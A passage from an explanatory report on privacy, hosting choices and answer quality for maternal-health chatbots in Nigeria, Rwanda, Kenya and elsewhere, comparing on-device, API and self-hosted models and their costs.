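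Nigeria has imposed much larger fines, though not in health. WeeTracker's *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up* (2026) cites a $500,000 fine on the television company MultiChoice. Nigeria's consumer protection agency also fined Meta $220 million in 2024 over WhatsApp's handling of Nigerians' data, and a tribunal upheld the fine in 2025. The case shows that an African authority can pursue the company that carries the chatbot's messages. Diarra's *Nigeria Forces Every Government Agency to Appoint a Data Protection Officer* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the federal government ordered all its ministries and agencies to appoint data protection officers. The order should at least give patients of federal health services someone to complain to.

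Rwanda's NCSA has concentrated on training. allAfrica's *Why 2026 Is the Year of Accountability for Data Controllers and Processors* (2026), an opinion piece by a Rwandan legal adviser, reports that the NCSA has trained more than 100 public-sector data protection officers and held workshops for pharmacists. No fine in the health sector under the 2021 law is publicly known. But in 2017 Rwanda's telecoms regulator fined MTN Rwanda about $8.5 million for running its IT services from Uganda, so a programme should not assume that the storage rule will go unenforced.

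India cannot yet enforce its new duties. When a hacker offered the records of millions of customers of the insurer Star Health through Telegram chatbots in 2024, there was no data protection board to investigate. The new Board will have four members, according to Mathrubhumi, for a country of more than 1.4 billion people. It will work online, which should help complainants who live far from Delhi, but four members can hardly examine many health services closely. Patients will also lose a route to compensation, because the new Act repeals the provision that let people claim for careless handling of sensitive data, and the fines go to the state. In South Africa, a patient can sue for damages without proving that the programme was negligent.

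### WHO guidance and African Union agreements

International guidance fits the chatbot more closely than most of these statutes do. The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, part of its series *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, covers general-purpose models like those that power ChatGPT. It recommends that governments appoint a regulator to assess such models for use in healthcare. It also recommends independent audits of data protection and human rights once a model is widely used, with results broken down by characteristics such as age and disability.

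None of the four data protection laws requires this last step, though such an audit could show, for example, that a name-removal tool worked for English messages but failed for Hausa ones. WHO guidance is advice to governments, companies and health services. It does not bind the programme, and a patient could not sue over a breach of it. It becomes binding only when a body with power over the programme adopts it, such as a ministry in a tender, a funder in a grant agreement or an ethics committee in its approval.

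The African Union's Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and data protection binds only the states that ratify it. It came into force in June 2023, after fifteen countries, including Rwanda, had ratified it. It requires them to restrict the use of health data and to stop transfers to countries outside the Union that lack adequate protection, unless the national regulator authorises the transfer. The treaty's requirements apply to a chatbot's operator only through Rwandan law.

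Other African Union documents have differing aims. The 2022 Data Policy Framework encourages data to flow between African countries and urges governments to weigh the costs of localisation. The 2024 Continental AI Strategy calls for more African data, computing power and skills. The digital trade protocol to the continental free trade agreement, adopted in 2024, generally bars its parties from forcing each other's companies to use local computers, with exceptions for public policy. Once in force, it could help a Nigerian company serve Rwandan patients from Lagos, but it would not help an American model provider.

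### Should patients' data have to stay in the country?

Supporters of localisation argue that a country cannot protect data outside its reach, an argument campaigners also made against Kenya's health agreement with the United States. Rwanda's NCSA, for example, can inspect a server in Kigali but not one abroad. Letting patients' messages leave freely may also be unfair, because they are valuable for building medical AI and the government may later have to buy products that its own citizens helped to create.

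Legal reach depends on who controls the data as much as on where it is stored, which weakens the legal-reach argument for localisation. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid order can require an American company to hand over data it controls, wherever it stores them. Keeping a South African patient's messages on an American company's server in Johannesburg would therefore not put them beyond the reach of American authorities. *Rwanda's law on the protection of personal data and privacy* has a more direct remedy than localisation. Article 39 requires foreign organisations that handle the data of people in Rwanda to appoint a representative there who can answer to the regulator.

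Local storage can increase the danger for some patients because it makes their messages easier for their own police to obtain. Nigerian law punishes same-sex relations with long prison sentences, so a man in Kano who tells an HIV chatbot about his male partner may have more to fear from a police search of the clinic's server than from a contractor in California. Storing his records abroad doesn't make him safe, since the police can also demand them from the programme, but requiring every copy to stay in Nigeria removes one possible protection.

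Security is a practical objection to local hosting, since a district hospital may have one technician while a large cloud company can employ hundreds of specialists. In June 2024 attackers used ransomware against South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service, which ran its own systems inside the country. The attack deleted the service's backups and delayed test results in public hospitals for weeks. But foreign hosting depends on international cables. Damage to undersea cables off West Africa in March 2024 disrupted the internet in Nigeria and several of its neighbours. A model on a server in Lagos might have kept working, though patients could have had trouble reaching it through WhatsApp.

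Localisation also disadvantages a small country more than a large one. Amazon and Microsoft run data centres in India and South Africa, and Meta will store WhatsApp messages in either country. None of these companies is likely to build similar facilities for Rwanda's 14 million people just to comply with a storage rule. A strict rule would leave a Rwandan programme with open-weight models on local machines and no access to commercial models that run only on their makers' servers. If those commercial models give better advice in Kinyarwanda, localisation would mean worse answers for pregnant women. Nobody appears to have compared this loss with the number of privacy breaches that localisation prevents.

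Much of the dispute comes from treating every copy of a message alike. The case for storing data in the country is strongest for the programme's own database, which holds names, numbers and years of conversations, because a regulator may need to inspect it and a patient may need their records deleted. Keeping a general question in Kigali would protect almost nobody if the question isn't linked to a patient. Rwanda's permits come close to making this distinction by requiring that transferred data be anonymised, but the law itself applies the same storage rule to an appointment reminder and an HIV diagnosis.

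## Can the model run on a phone, without the internet?

A small language model can run on a phone that has enough memory. A question typed on that phone then doesn't need to leave it, so no LLM provider logs the question and answering it involves no cross-border data transfer. Current small models need about 6 GB of memory, more than cheap phones have, and they give worse answers than larger models. Health workers in Uganda have tried one such tool, but the developers of two better-documented systems, in Zanzibar and Nigeria, have tested them only on prepared questions.

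### Making the model small enough

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and the phone has to hold them in memory while it writes an answer. The memory they need, in bytes, is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used for each one, then divided by eight, because a byte has eight bits.

| Bits per parameter | Sum for 4 billion parameters | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 billion × 16 ÷ 8 | 8 GB |
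| 8 | 4 billion × 8 ÷ 8 | 4 GB |
| 4 | 4 billion × 4 ÷ 8 | 2 GB |

Developers can shrink a model by giving it fewer parameters or by storing each parameter in fewer bits, which is called quantization. Going from 16 bits to four reduces the number of values a parameter can take from 65,536 to 16. For each small group of parameters, the software finds their range and rounds each one to the nearest of 16 steps across it. If the steps run from −0.75 to 0.75 at intervals of 0.1, for example, a parameter of 0.137 becomes 0.15.

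The phone also needs working memory for the question, the earlier conversation, the app and Android. The model in MAM-AI, the Zanzibar system, takes about 3.3 GB when running, partly because the phone must store parameters that the model's advertised 4 billion doesn't count. Android and the app add 1.5 to 2 GB, so the phone needs at least 6 GB of memory and preferably 8.

Okenla, Maurice and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-First Quantized AI*, tried a version with half as many parameters for HelpMum, a Nigerian health organisation. Android shut it down while it was starting on a simulated 4 GB phone, although in theory it fits on a phone of that size.

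### Looking up guidelines on the phone

A small model can store fewer medical facts than a large one. Developers therefore often use retrieval-augmented generation, as EmpatIA did in Peru, so that the model answers from guidelines stored on the phone. They cut the guidelines into short passages. In the MAM-AI app, a second, much smaller model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a nurse asks a question, the app converts the question the same way, finds the three passages with the closest numbers and gives them to the main model. The answer cites the passages so that the nurse can check it.

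HelpMum's app searches for matching words instead. This needs no second model, although the app can pick a passage that shares words with the question but is about something else.

The wording of a question can also change the answer. MAM-AI's developer asked about the same pregnant patient twice, first describing "severe nausea" and then using the medical term, hyperemesis gravidarum. The first search found a passage on treatment, and the answer named several medicines. The second search returned three passages, including a definition and a student exercise, and the answer recommended "an antiemetic" without naming one.

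### MAM-AI in Zanzibar

*MAM\*AI*, from the Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute, describes a chatbot for nurses who provide midwifery care in Zanzibar's public health facilities, often without easy access to reliable guidance. The institute is developing it with Harvard University and other partners. The chatbot runs Google's Gemma 4 model, with 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each, and searches 87 guideline documents split into 63,650 passages.

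No nurse or patient has used MAM-AI in real care. The team planned a study with nurse-midwives, but a funding delay prevented it. Instead, the developer tested the system on 312 written cases from Kenya and about 1,200 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. Another LLM graded the answers, and no clinician checked them. Okenla and colleagues list the technical report on MAM-AI as withdrawn, without giving a reason, so its figures are provisional.

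The table compares three models on the Kenyan cases, with the same instructions and guideline search. Gemma 3n is an older Google model of similar size. Qwen3.5 has about 100 times as many parameters and needs a powerful server.

| | Gemma 4, on a phone | Gemma 3n, on a phone | Qwen3.5, on a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key facts included | 28% | 35% | 42% |
| Potentially harmful answers | 15.7% | 31.4% | 12.5% |
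| Answers flagged as dangerous, out of 312 | 1 | 11 | 0 |

Gemma 3n was more informative, but the developer chose Gemma 4 because it was safer. A second LLM reviewed the flagged answers and judged that Gemma 4's were correct first aid for choking, but that about 10 of Gemma 3n's 11 were real errors. In one test, Gemma 3n gave a syphilis dose that was about ten times too low. More detailed instructions improved the server model, which then included 55% of key facts and gave potentially harmful answers 4.2% of the time. With the same instructions, Gemma 4 also included more key facts (34%), but its share of potentially harmful answers rose to 17.0%.

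The developer concluded that the small model, not the search, limits the quality of the answers. On a separate set of 3,185 questions, MAM-AI's search came third of seven methods, within about eight percentage points of the best cloud service. Yet giving Gemma 4 the passages from the search reduced its share of key facts on the Kenyan cases from 33% to 28%. When the developer turned the search off and tried models of different sizes, the share of key facts rose from 27% with 2 billion parameters to about 47% with around 30 billion, and the rate of harmful answers fell from 26% to between 6% and 9%. Even larger models did no better on key facts.

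These results are good evidence that a model's size matters, but quantization made almost no difference. The 4-billion-parameter model included 32% to 33% of key facts whether it used 4, 8 or 16 bits. The evidence that the search works well is weaker, because the passages it found for the Kenyan cases scored an average of only 2.1 out of 6 for relevance. On HealthBench, passages lowered larger models' scores by more than they lowered Gemma 4's, so small models aren't the only ones that fail to benefit from them.

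MAM-AI took 43 seconds to produce a typical answer on the main processor of an expensive tablet with 16 GB of memory, or 19 seconds with its graphics chip. The developer measured these times before rewriting the model's instructions to produce fuller answers, so nurses would probably wait longer, especially on cheaper phones. MAM-AI works only in English, although people in Zanzibar speak Swahili. Google DeepMind's *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap* describes a small Swahili translation model that runs offline, but translation could add errors.

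### HelpMum's assistant in Nigeria

HelpMum designed its assistant for pregnant women, new mothers and caregivers as well as community health workers, so a patient could use it without a nurse present. To choose a model, Okenla and colleagues ran 45 simulated conversations with each of two candidates, and an LLM graded how well each model used details from earlier in the conversation. Gemma 4's 2-billion-parameter version scored 3.89 out of 4, and a smaller Qwen model scored 2.18. The Qwen model answered about twice as fast, but HelpMum chose Gemma because a chatbot needs to use what a woman has already told it.

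Both models also answered 150 questions prepared by HelpMum's doctors, 20 of them about emergencies. After HelpMum chose Gemma, clinicians rated its answers from 0 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety, relevance and clarity. An answer passed if it averaged at least 3.2 and no rater marked a critical error. The answers averaged 3.80 overall, and 147 passed. Two of the other three averaged below 3.2, and one rater marked a critical error in the third.

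The raters disagreed, which makes the pass rate less reliable. On completeness, two of the three gave average scores of 3.97, while the third gave 2.63. Their agreement on safety was 0.04, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Even one critical error in 150 answers would mean about 67 a day for a service that receives 10,000 questions a day, as PROMPTS does in Kenya. Everyday questions may be easier than those in HelpMum's test set, though.

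Searching the stored passages made little difference on average. The app found passages it considered suitable for 74 of the 150 questions, and an LLM compared the answers written with and without them. The passages improved 11 answers and made four worse. Another 52 were about equally good either way, and seven were worse in some respect without clear evidence that the passages were the cause. In one of the four cases where the passages made the answer worse, the app responded to a question about which health records to keep with advice about diet.

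The median wait of 14.3 seconds comes from nine requests on one Samsung phone with 6 GB of memory. The waits ranged from 10.5 to 25.5 seconds, and none of the requests used the search. These results show that the model can run on such a phone, but they are little evidence of how it would perform over a full day of use or on other phones. No patients took part in any of the tests.

Health workers have used a similar tool in Uganda, according to Google's *Offline MedGemma deployment for health workers in rural Uganda*. Crane AI Labs built the app, EaseHealth, on Google's 4-billion-parameter medical model. In a five-day trial at 15 facilities, 268 workers agreed to take part and recorded at least 87 assessments offline. An answer took about 40 seconds on a phone with 8 GB of memory. During a difficult birth, the app warned a midwife about eclampsia, a dangerous complication that causes seizures.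 She checked for it and ruled it out, and the mother delivered safely. The trial shows that workers can use an offline model during care, but Google reports no comparison with care given without the app.

### What stays private and what does not

If Neema's community health worker asks an offline model about her, the question doesn't reach an LLM company, so no contractor there can read it and no court can order the company to keep it. Meta doesn't receive it either, because the model runs in a separate app, not in WhatsApp. EaseHealth also turns speech into text on the phone, whereas an app that relies on the phone's ordinary dictation service might send the recording to another company.

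The phone then becomes the main place where someone could read the conversation.

| What could expose the conversation | Protection | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A lost or stolen phone | A screen lock, encrypted storage and remote erasure | Remote erasure works only when the phone is online |
| A relative who shares the phone | A separate PIN, a neutral app name and no message previews | A locked app may make the relative suspicious |
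| Stored chat history | Deleting each chat when the user closes it | She cannot reread the advice |
| Automatic backup to an online account | Excluding chats from backups | The chats are lost with the phone |
| Synchronisation when the phone reconnects | Uploading nothing, or only counts of questions by topic | The programme learns less about bad answers |

Bhishak's *Patient Records*, a page about a prescribing app, warns that anyone who loses the phone also loses the records stored only on it. The app also blocks screenshots of patient data. Losing a conversation with a chatbot may not matter much, but a clinic shouldn't keep its only record of a patient's treatment on a phone.

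Synchronisation can undo most of the privacy gain. HelpMum's app answers without the internet, but it also saves conversations and usage records and sends them to HelpMum's service when the phone reconnects. In tests, 46 of 47 recorded transfers succeeded. A woman might reasonably assume that an offline app keeps her questions on her phone. Once her questions reach the service, a thief can steal them from its database, and if the server is abroad, the rules on cross-border transfers apply.

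A safer app would upload no conversations by default. If a user wanted to report a bad answer, she could press a button, see exactly what the app would send and delete any personal details first.

The app may also put other people's information on the phone. HelpMum made its 21,673 stored passages from 36,636 records of earlier chats. Okenla and colleagues describe how clinicians checked the medical content, but they don't mention whether the people who wrote the messages consented or whether their names were removed. If a name remained in a passage, every phone with the app would have a copy of it.

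### Phones, batteries and missed mistakes

Most patients could not use these systems today. Only 24% of Africa's population owned a smartphone in 2024, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*, which draws on figures from GSMA, the mobile operators' association. An entry-level phone in sub-Saharan Africa cost about $39, or 26% of average monthly income (measured as GDP per person), and phones this cheap have much less than 6 GB of memory. Women in low- and middle-income countries are 13% less likely than men to own a smartphone, a gap of about 210 million women, according to GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet*.

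Suitable phones may become harder to afford because AI data centres compete with phone makers for memory chips. GSMA warned that this demand was raising phone prices (ITWeb, 2026, *AI boom threatens smartphone affordability*). Memory already accounts for more than 64% of component costs in phones under $99, according to the research firm Omdia (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Sub-$400 smartphone shipments to take a knock*). Africa's smartphone shipments were 12% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier (Davison, 2026, *Memory crisis weighs on Africa’s smartphone market*).

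A smaller system could run on cheaper phones if it covered fewer subjects. *Pocket RAG* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an offline first-aid assistant that uses no more than 2 GB of memory, with a reported accuracy of 94.5% on questions about physical injuries. The same approach may not work as well for pregnancy care, which involves more conditions, medicines and local rules than first aid does.

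Providing phones to health workers is more realistic than expecting patients to buy them. In Uganda, most workers' own phones had too little memory for EaseHealth. Suppose a suitable phone costs $150 and lasts three years, and each worker serves 1,000 people. That is $50 a year per worker, or five cents a year per person served.

Neither MAM-AI's developer nor HelpMum measured battery drain or overheating. As a rough estimate, if the processor draws an extra 5 watts for 43 seconds, each answer uses about 0.3% of a typical 5,000 mAh battery, and 30 answers use about 9%. This is manageable for a nurse who can charge her phone every night but harder for a worker without electricity at home. A phone also slows down when it gets hot, so later answers could take longer.

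An offline app can keep giving old advice after a guideline changes. Developers can replace the stored guidelines without retraining the model, and a worker at a remote clinic could install the new version from a memory card. MAM-AI's collection of passages is about 275 MB, compared with 3.66 GB for its model. The app should show the date of its guidelines and warn the user when they are too old. New documents can also conflict with existing ones. MAM-AI's developer found 16 conflicts between passages, including one between two World Health Organization documents that give different starting points for active labour.

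The hardest safety problem is that managers cannot see a dangerous answer if it stays on the phone. If a service keeps conversations on a server, its managers can find a wrong dose, contact the patient and correct the system for everyone. With an offline programme, they depend on users to notice and report mistakes, which a patient may be unable to do. MAM-AI's developer looked for a signal in the search results that would show when the app should not answer, but found none that was accurate enough.

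An offline model can't alert a nurse either. If Neema writes that she is bleeding, the app should immediately show fixed emergency instructions approved by clinicians and a button that calls for help. This part of the app should not depend on the model.

### Does privacy justify a weaker answer?

Critics of on-device models can argue that wrong advice about bleeding, which may kill a woman, is a greater danger than a message in a provider's log, which may never harm her. The MAM-AI tests partly support this. Without the guideline search, about 16% of the phone model's answers to the Kenyan cases were harmful, compared with 6% to 9% for models of around 30 billion parameters, a difference of about 70 to 100 harmful answers per 1,000 questions. However, an LLM graded the answers, and a trained nurse would probably recognise some of the mistakes before acting on them.

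Some evidence favours small models. In *Offline Surgical QA with Decomposed Retrieval and Synthesis for Resource-Constrained Settings*, a 3-billion-parameter model with an improved search answered 63% of surgical questions correctly on a laptop, compared with 42.5% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o is now an old model, and success on surgical questions doesn't show that a model on a phone would be safe for advising pregnant women.

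Other African studies do not test this choice directly. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, clinicians preferred Nigerian health workers' answers when the workers had help from ChatGPT-3.5, but the study did not include an offline model. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLMs with Rwandan clinicians, but all five were too large for a phone.

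The harm from exposure is harder to count because there is no reliable estimate of how often health chatbots leak data. The right choice therefore depends on the question and on what else is available. A health worker who asks for the normal blood pressure in pregnancy reveals almost nothing about a patient, so she should use the better online model when she has a connection. Where there is no signal, the choice is between the phone model and no model. A woman who would never ask about HIV or violence if she thought a company might read her words faces the same choice.

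For now, on-device models are better suited to trained health workers in places with poor connections than to patients on their own. Neema probably doesn't have a phone with 6 GB of memory, and even if she did, her husband could open the app. When there is a connection, a programme that can afford the hardware and maintenance staff could avoid much of the trade-off by running a model of around 30 billion parameters on its own server.

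## Can a health programme run the model on a server it controls?

A health programme can run an open-weight model on computers it owns or rents, so that no LLM company receives its patients' messages. Jacaranda Health does this for PROMPTS, its SMS service for mothers, on machines rented from Amazon. But another company still controls rented hardware, and a programme that buys its own server has to keep it running and secure.

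### Five ways to host the model

A programme has the least control when a nurse pastes Neema's message into a personal ChatGPT account. The programme has no contract with the provider and can't see or delete the chat. The provider's contractors may read it, and the provider may train on it unless the nurse has turned off training in her settings.

A paid API comes with a contract, which can forbid the company to train on the programme's data and limit how long it keeps that data. The strictest contracts allow no retention. The New York court's order to preserve chats did not cover OpenAI's customers with such an agreement, and a company can't hand over text it never stored. But the company's computers still have to process Neema's message to answer it, and the programme can't check that the company kept no copy.

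A contract that mentions only "prompts" may leave other data unprotected, so it should also cover answers, error logs, backups, copies kept to detect misuse and anything that subcontractors hold. The programme should avoid optional features that store conversation threads or uploaded files. Vota also recommends terms for leaving a supplier, including the right to export data, help with the move and no penalty for ending the contract. Without these terms, a programme might stay with a provider whose privacy terms have worsened, because patients can't go without answers during a move.

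Some providers let customers choose a region. The programme should ask whether the choice covers processing as well as storage, because a provider may store text in one country and process it in another when its local computers are busy.

A programme that runs an open-weight model, whether on rented cloud machines or its own server, doesn't need to send patient data to the LLM company. A cloud company normally promises not to look at what customers do on its machines, but it controls the hardware, so the programme has to trust that promise.

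| Option | Who can read the text | Which country's courts can demand it | What the programme must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer account | The account holder and the provider's staff and contractors | The provider's home country, and often others where it does business | The consumer terms and each worker's settings |
| Paid API without retention or training | The provider, while it writes the answer | The same, but there should be no stored text to demand | A promise it can't check |
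| API with regional processing | The provider, possibly including staff abroad | The provider's home country and the data centre's | That the text stays in the region |
| Open-weight model on rented machines | The programme's staff and, in principle, the cloud company | The programme's country, the cloud company's and the data centre's | The cloud company, and its own security settings |
| Its own server in the country | The programme's staff and anyone who breaks in | The programme's country | Its own staff, software and locks |

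These options differ only in what happens to the text at the model. None of them removes the other copies of Neema's message.

### Whose courts can reach the server?

A server's location does not determine which governments can demand its contents. In 2013, American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for a customer's emails stored in Dublin. The company refused to hand them over, and an appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, so American companies can no longer refuse a valid order just because the data are abroad.

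A Kenyan programme that rents machines in Cape Town from an American company therefore has to consider South African, American and Kenyan law. If it rented a server in Frankfurt from a Kenyan company, German courts could issue orders covering the server, but the CLOUD Act would probably not apply. American authorities could order a charity based in the United States to hand over data, even from a server in its own Nairobi office.

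American officials still need a warrant or another valid legal order, and no such order for an African health chatbot's messages is publicly known. A provider can challenge an order that would break another country's law, but the CLOUD Act's special procedure for doing so covers only countries that have an agreement with the United States, which Kenya does not. In June 2025 a senior lawyer for Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without French approval, though he added that this had never happened.

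If the programme encrypts its database and keeps the keys itself, the cloud company can hand over only unreadable files. This doesn't work for data sent to the model, which needs readable text to write an answer.

Confidential computing partly solves this problem. The processor encrypts the part of its memory that the model uses, with keys that stay inside the chip, so the cloud company's staff can't read Neema's message while the model is working on it. The programme's software first requests a signed report of which program the chip has started, and sends data only if the report matches the approved version.

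With confidential computing, the programme has to trust the chip maker as well as its own code. In 2025, researchers who had physical access to servers broke protections of this kind on Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Confidential computing also can't protect a message that the programme's own software copies into a log. It is most useful to a programme that has to rent servers from a foreign company and has an engineer who can set it up.

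### What "self-hosted" means at PROMPTS

PROMPTS had reached 4.4 million mothers in four African countries by 20 November 2026 (Williams, *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers*, 2026). It receives about 15,000 questions a day (NPR, *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?*, 2026). The software flags about 7% of messages as possibly urgent and sends them straight to a nurse.

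Jacaranda Health began with software that only sorted messages. Its 2023 paper, *Triaging High Volume Code Mixed Maternal Healthcare Queries in Low Resource Settings*, describes how its engineers took 939,819 questions that mothers had sent between July 2021 and July 2022, hid 15% of the words in each, and trained a model to predict them. This taught the model how mothers write in Swahili, other Kenyan languages and Sheng, which mixes Swahili and English. Clinically trained staff had labelled 162,525 questions with one of 176 topics, and the engineers used labelled questions to teach the model to recognise each topic.

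The answering model, UlizaLlama, followed in October 2023. Jacaranda built the first version on Meta's Llama 2. It later trained Llama 3 separately in each of several African languages, merged the results and fine-tuned the combined model, according to Jacaranda Health's *Jacaranda launches open source LLM in five African languages* (2024). At that stage, staff still reviewed and edited answers before mothers received them. According to Citizen Digital, a second model now checks each draft, and the system sends an answer automatically only if it scores above 90%. A programme that copies this design should also run the checking model on its own machines, or an outside company will receive the text.

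Hamilton's *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa* reports that in 2025 the PROMPTS model answered about 70% of questions and about a dozen nurses handled the rest. An earlier version without an LLM sent automated guidance in roughly 86% of cases, according to *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). The two systems did different jobs, so the lower share does not show that the LLM is worse. If nurses still handled 30% of 15,000 questions a day, they would read 4,500 messages daily, and self-hosting would not reduce the number of people who see those messages.

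Jacaranda Health promotes UlizaLlama to other organisations as a model they can run on their own servers with "complete data privacy". For PROMPTS, "self-hosted" means that Jacaranda controls the model but rents the computers. Jacaranda's 2023 paper describes a system that ran its sorting model, message-handling software and databases on Amazon's cloud. AWS confirms that Jacaranda later used Llama 3 with Amazon's databases.

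This arrangement still has advantages. Jacaranda can use Meta's model without sending mothers' questions to Meta, and no LLM company can change the retention terms. Jacaranda can also replace the model without sending messages to a new supplier. It appears to have switched models, since *Demo: Building Maternal Health LLMs for Low-Resource Settings* describes a version based on Llama 3, while MIT Solve now says the system is based on Google's Gemma.

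"Complete" privacy is still an exaggeration, because Amazon is an American company subject to the CLOUD Act. Amazon's only African cloud region is in Cape Town, so the messages probably leave Kenya, which raises the unresolved question about section 47 of the Digital Health Act. Jacaranda's data protection policy does not name a hosting country, so a mother would have to ask where her questions are stored.

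### Did mothers agree to the training?

Jacaranda reported in a 2023 paper that it obtained consent to use the data through a message sent to each mother after she enrolled. The paper doesn't quote the message, so it is unclear whether mothers knew that their questions would train a model. Jacaranda said that it did not collect names or addresses and that it masked phone numbers in storage. However, a mother can type her name into a question, and the paper describes no step for removing names from the training text.

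Vatsa and colleagues' trial gives a better idea of what some women were told. Study staff enrolled the women at clinics in November and December 2021, gave them general information about PROMPTS, explained that it aimed to reduce delays in seeking care, and promised to protect their data. About 85% of the women surveyed said they had joined, so refusing was evidently possible. The published account of this conversation does not mention model training. Jacaranda trained its sorting model on questions from July 2021 to July 2022, so these women's questions may well be among them.

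Jacaranda has since strengthened the process. According to Williams, mothers now give consent twice, in person and by SMS, and Jacaranda tracks how many agree. It is not clear from his account whether the SMS includes a separate question about training.

Training on mothers' messages without asking them separately is easiest to justify for the sorting model, because it helps a nurse find a bleeding woman sooner, which is what mothers joined PROMPTS for. It is harder to justify for a model that Jacaranda Health gives to other organisations. Jacaranda has published UlizaLlama on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, but not its training data. If a published model has memorised a patient's words, anyone can search for them with as many prompts as they like, and its maker cannot withdraw copies that others have downloaded. No such leak from UlizaLlama is known.

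HelpMum in Nigeria has also trained models on users' conversations. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that HelpMum built from Llama 3.1, using public health material and anonymised chatbot logs. For *Enhancing Maternal Healthcare*, the research group IDinsight instead had Google's Gemini write imaginary maternal health messages and used them to train a model to recognise urgent ones. Invented messages protect patients better, but they may lack the misspellings and slang that real mothers use, so a programme should also test the model on a small set of real messages from women who have agreed.

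### How good is a model that fits on a small server?

Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, tested six open-weight models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. The "resource-constrained setting" in the paper's title is Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland, where the constraints were old computers and a ban on sending patient data to outside services. Money and electricity are scarcer in a Kenyan district hospital.

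The researchers had three graphics processors, the chips that do most of an LLM's calculations, with 24 GB of memory each. These were too old for the 16-bit format that many of the models use, so the software stored each parameter in 32 bits (4 bytes). A model with 24 billion parameters then needs 96 GB, more than the processors' combined 72 GB, so the software moved part of the model into the server's ordinary memory.

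| Task, in French unless stated | Material | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Find a planted fact | 500 discharge letters | F1 of 0.998 |
| Find names and other identifying details | 3,687 records | F1 of 0.34 |
| Find side effects of immunotherapy | 400 discharge letters | F1 of 0.35 |
| Translate into English | 20 discharge letters | Three models satisfied clinicians |
| Summarise for clinicians | 40 discharge letters | 0.169 out of 1 for overlap with a reference text |
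| Rewrite for patients | 14 discharge letters | No model satisfied clinicians overall |
| Suggest diagnoses and treatment | 10 neurology cases | No model satisfied clinicians |

The models could find a plainly stated fact in a long letter but did poorly on most tasks that required medical judgement. Extra medical training did not guarantee quality, as one model with such training invented information in 11 of 20 translations, while the general-purpose Mistral Small invented none.

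These results are a good reason not to download a small model and use it unchanged, but they are less relevant to a service like PROMPTS. Xu and colleagues gave the models no worked examples, no guidelines to consult and no extra training on the hospital's records, and they did not test patients' questions. A much smaller model that the hospital had trained on 3,010 of its own documents scored 0.94 at finding identifying details, compared with 0.34 for the best LLMs. Training on local text can evidently matter more than size for a narrow task, which supports Jacaranda's approach.

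Larger open-weight models come much closer to closed ones. In August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 30% on the hardest questions in the company's HealthBench, close to the 32% scored by o3, a closed OpenAI model released less than four months earlier. Both were well below GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the same week as the open model and which scored 46%. Running gpt-oss-120b takes a processor with about 80 GB of memory. Newer models have since replaced all three.

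In the Rwandan study by Rutunda and colleagues, community health workers supplied more than 5,000 real questions, and experts compared answers from LLMs and local clinicians. The LLMs generally did better, including the open-weight DeepSeek R1, although closed models scored highest. Quality fell slightly in the local language, according to CHW Central (2026). Nobody appears to have compared the newest open and closed models on patients' own messages in Swahili, so a programme would have to run that test itself before choosing a model.

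### What would it cost?

This example uses round, assumed prices because suppliers change theirs often. Suppose a programme wants to run a model with 30 billion parameters at 4 bits each. The model takes up 15 GB, so it fits on a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory and leaves some memory for conversations. At $1 an hour, one processor costs $720 for a 30-day month. The programme rents two, so the service keeps running if one fails, and pays $1,440 a month, however many messages arrive.

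API providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. Suppose each message uses 1,500 tokens of input, including instructions and passages from guidelines, and 300 tokens of output. A small commercial model might cost $0.25 per million input tokens and $2 per million output tokens, and a large one $2.50 and $15. The cost of one answer from the large model is then:

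(1,500 × $2.50 + 300 × $15) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.00825

The same sum for the small model gives about $0.001.

If the programme buys a server instead, it might pay $14,400 for the machine and $4,800 for batteries and a generator. Spread over four years, that is $400 a month. Running the server and its cooling at 1.5 kilowatts, with electricity at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, adds $216 a month, and a second internet line adds $100.

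Staff cost more than any of this. Suppose an engineer costs $2,500 a month, and an API needs a quarter of one engineer's time, rented machines need one full-time engineer, and an owned server needs one and a half. Staff would then cost $625 a month for the API, $2,500 for rented machines and $3,750 for an owned server.

| Option | Computing, 1,000 messages a day | Computing, 10,000 messages a day | Staff | Total, 1,000 a day | Total, 10,000 a day |
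|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model through an API | $29 | $293 | $625 | $654 | $918 |
| Large model through an API | $248 | $2,475 | $625 | $873 | $3,100 |
| Two rented processors | $1,440 | $1,440 | $2,500 | $3,940 | $3,940 |
| Owned server | $716 | $716 | $3,750 | $4,466 | $4,466 |

A programme handling 1,000 messages a day would pay more than four times as much to run its own model as to use the large commercial one. Most small programmes would do more for patients by spending the extra $3,000 a month on nurses. The two options cost the same at about 13,400 messages a day, slightly below the current traffic on PROMPTS, if two processors can handle that many. The small commercial model is cheaper than self-hosting at any realistic volume, but its answers may be worse.

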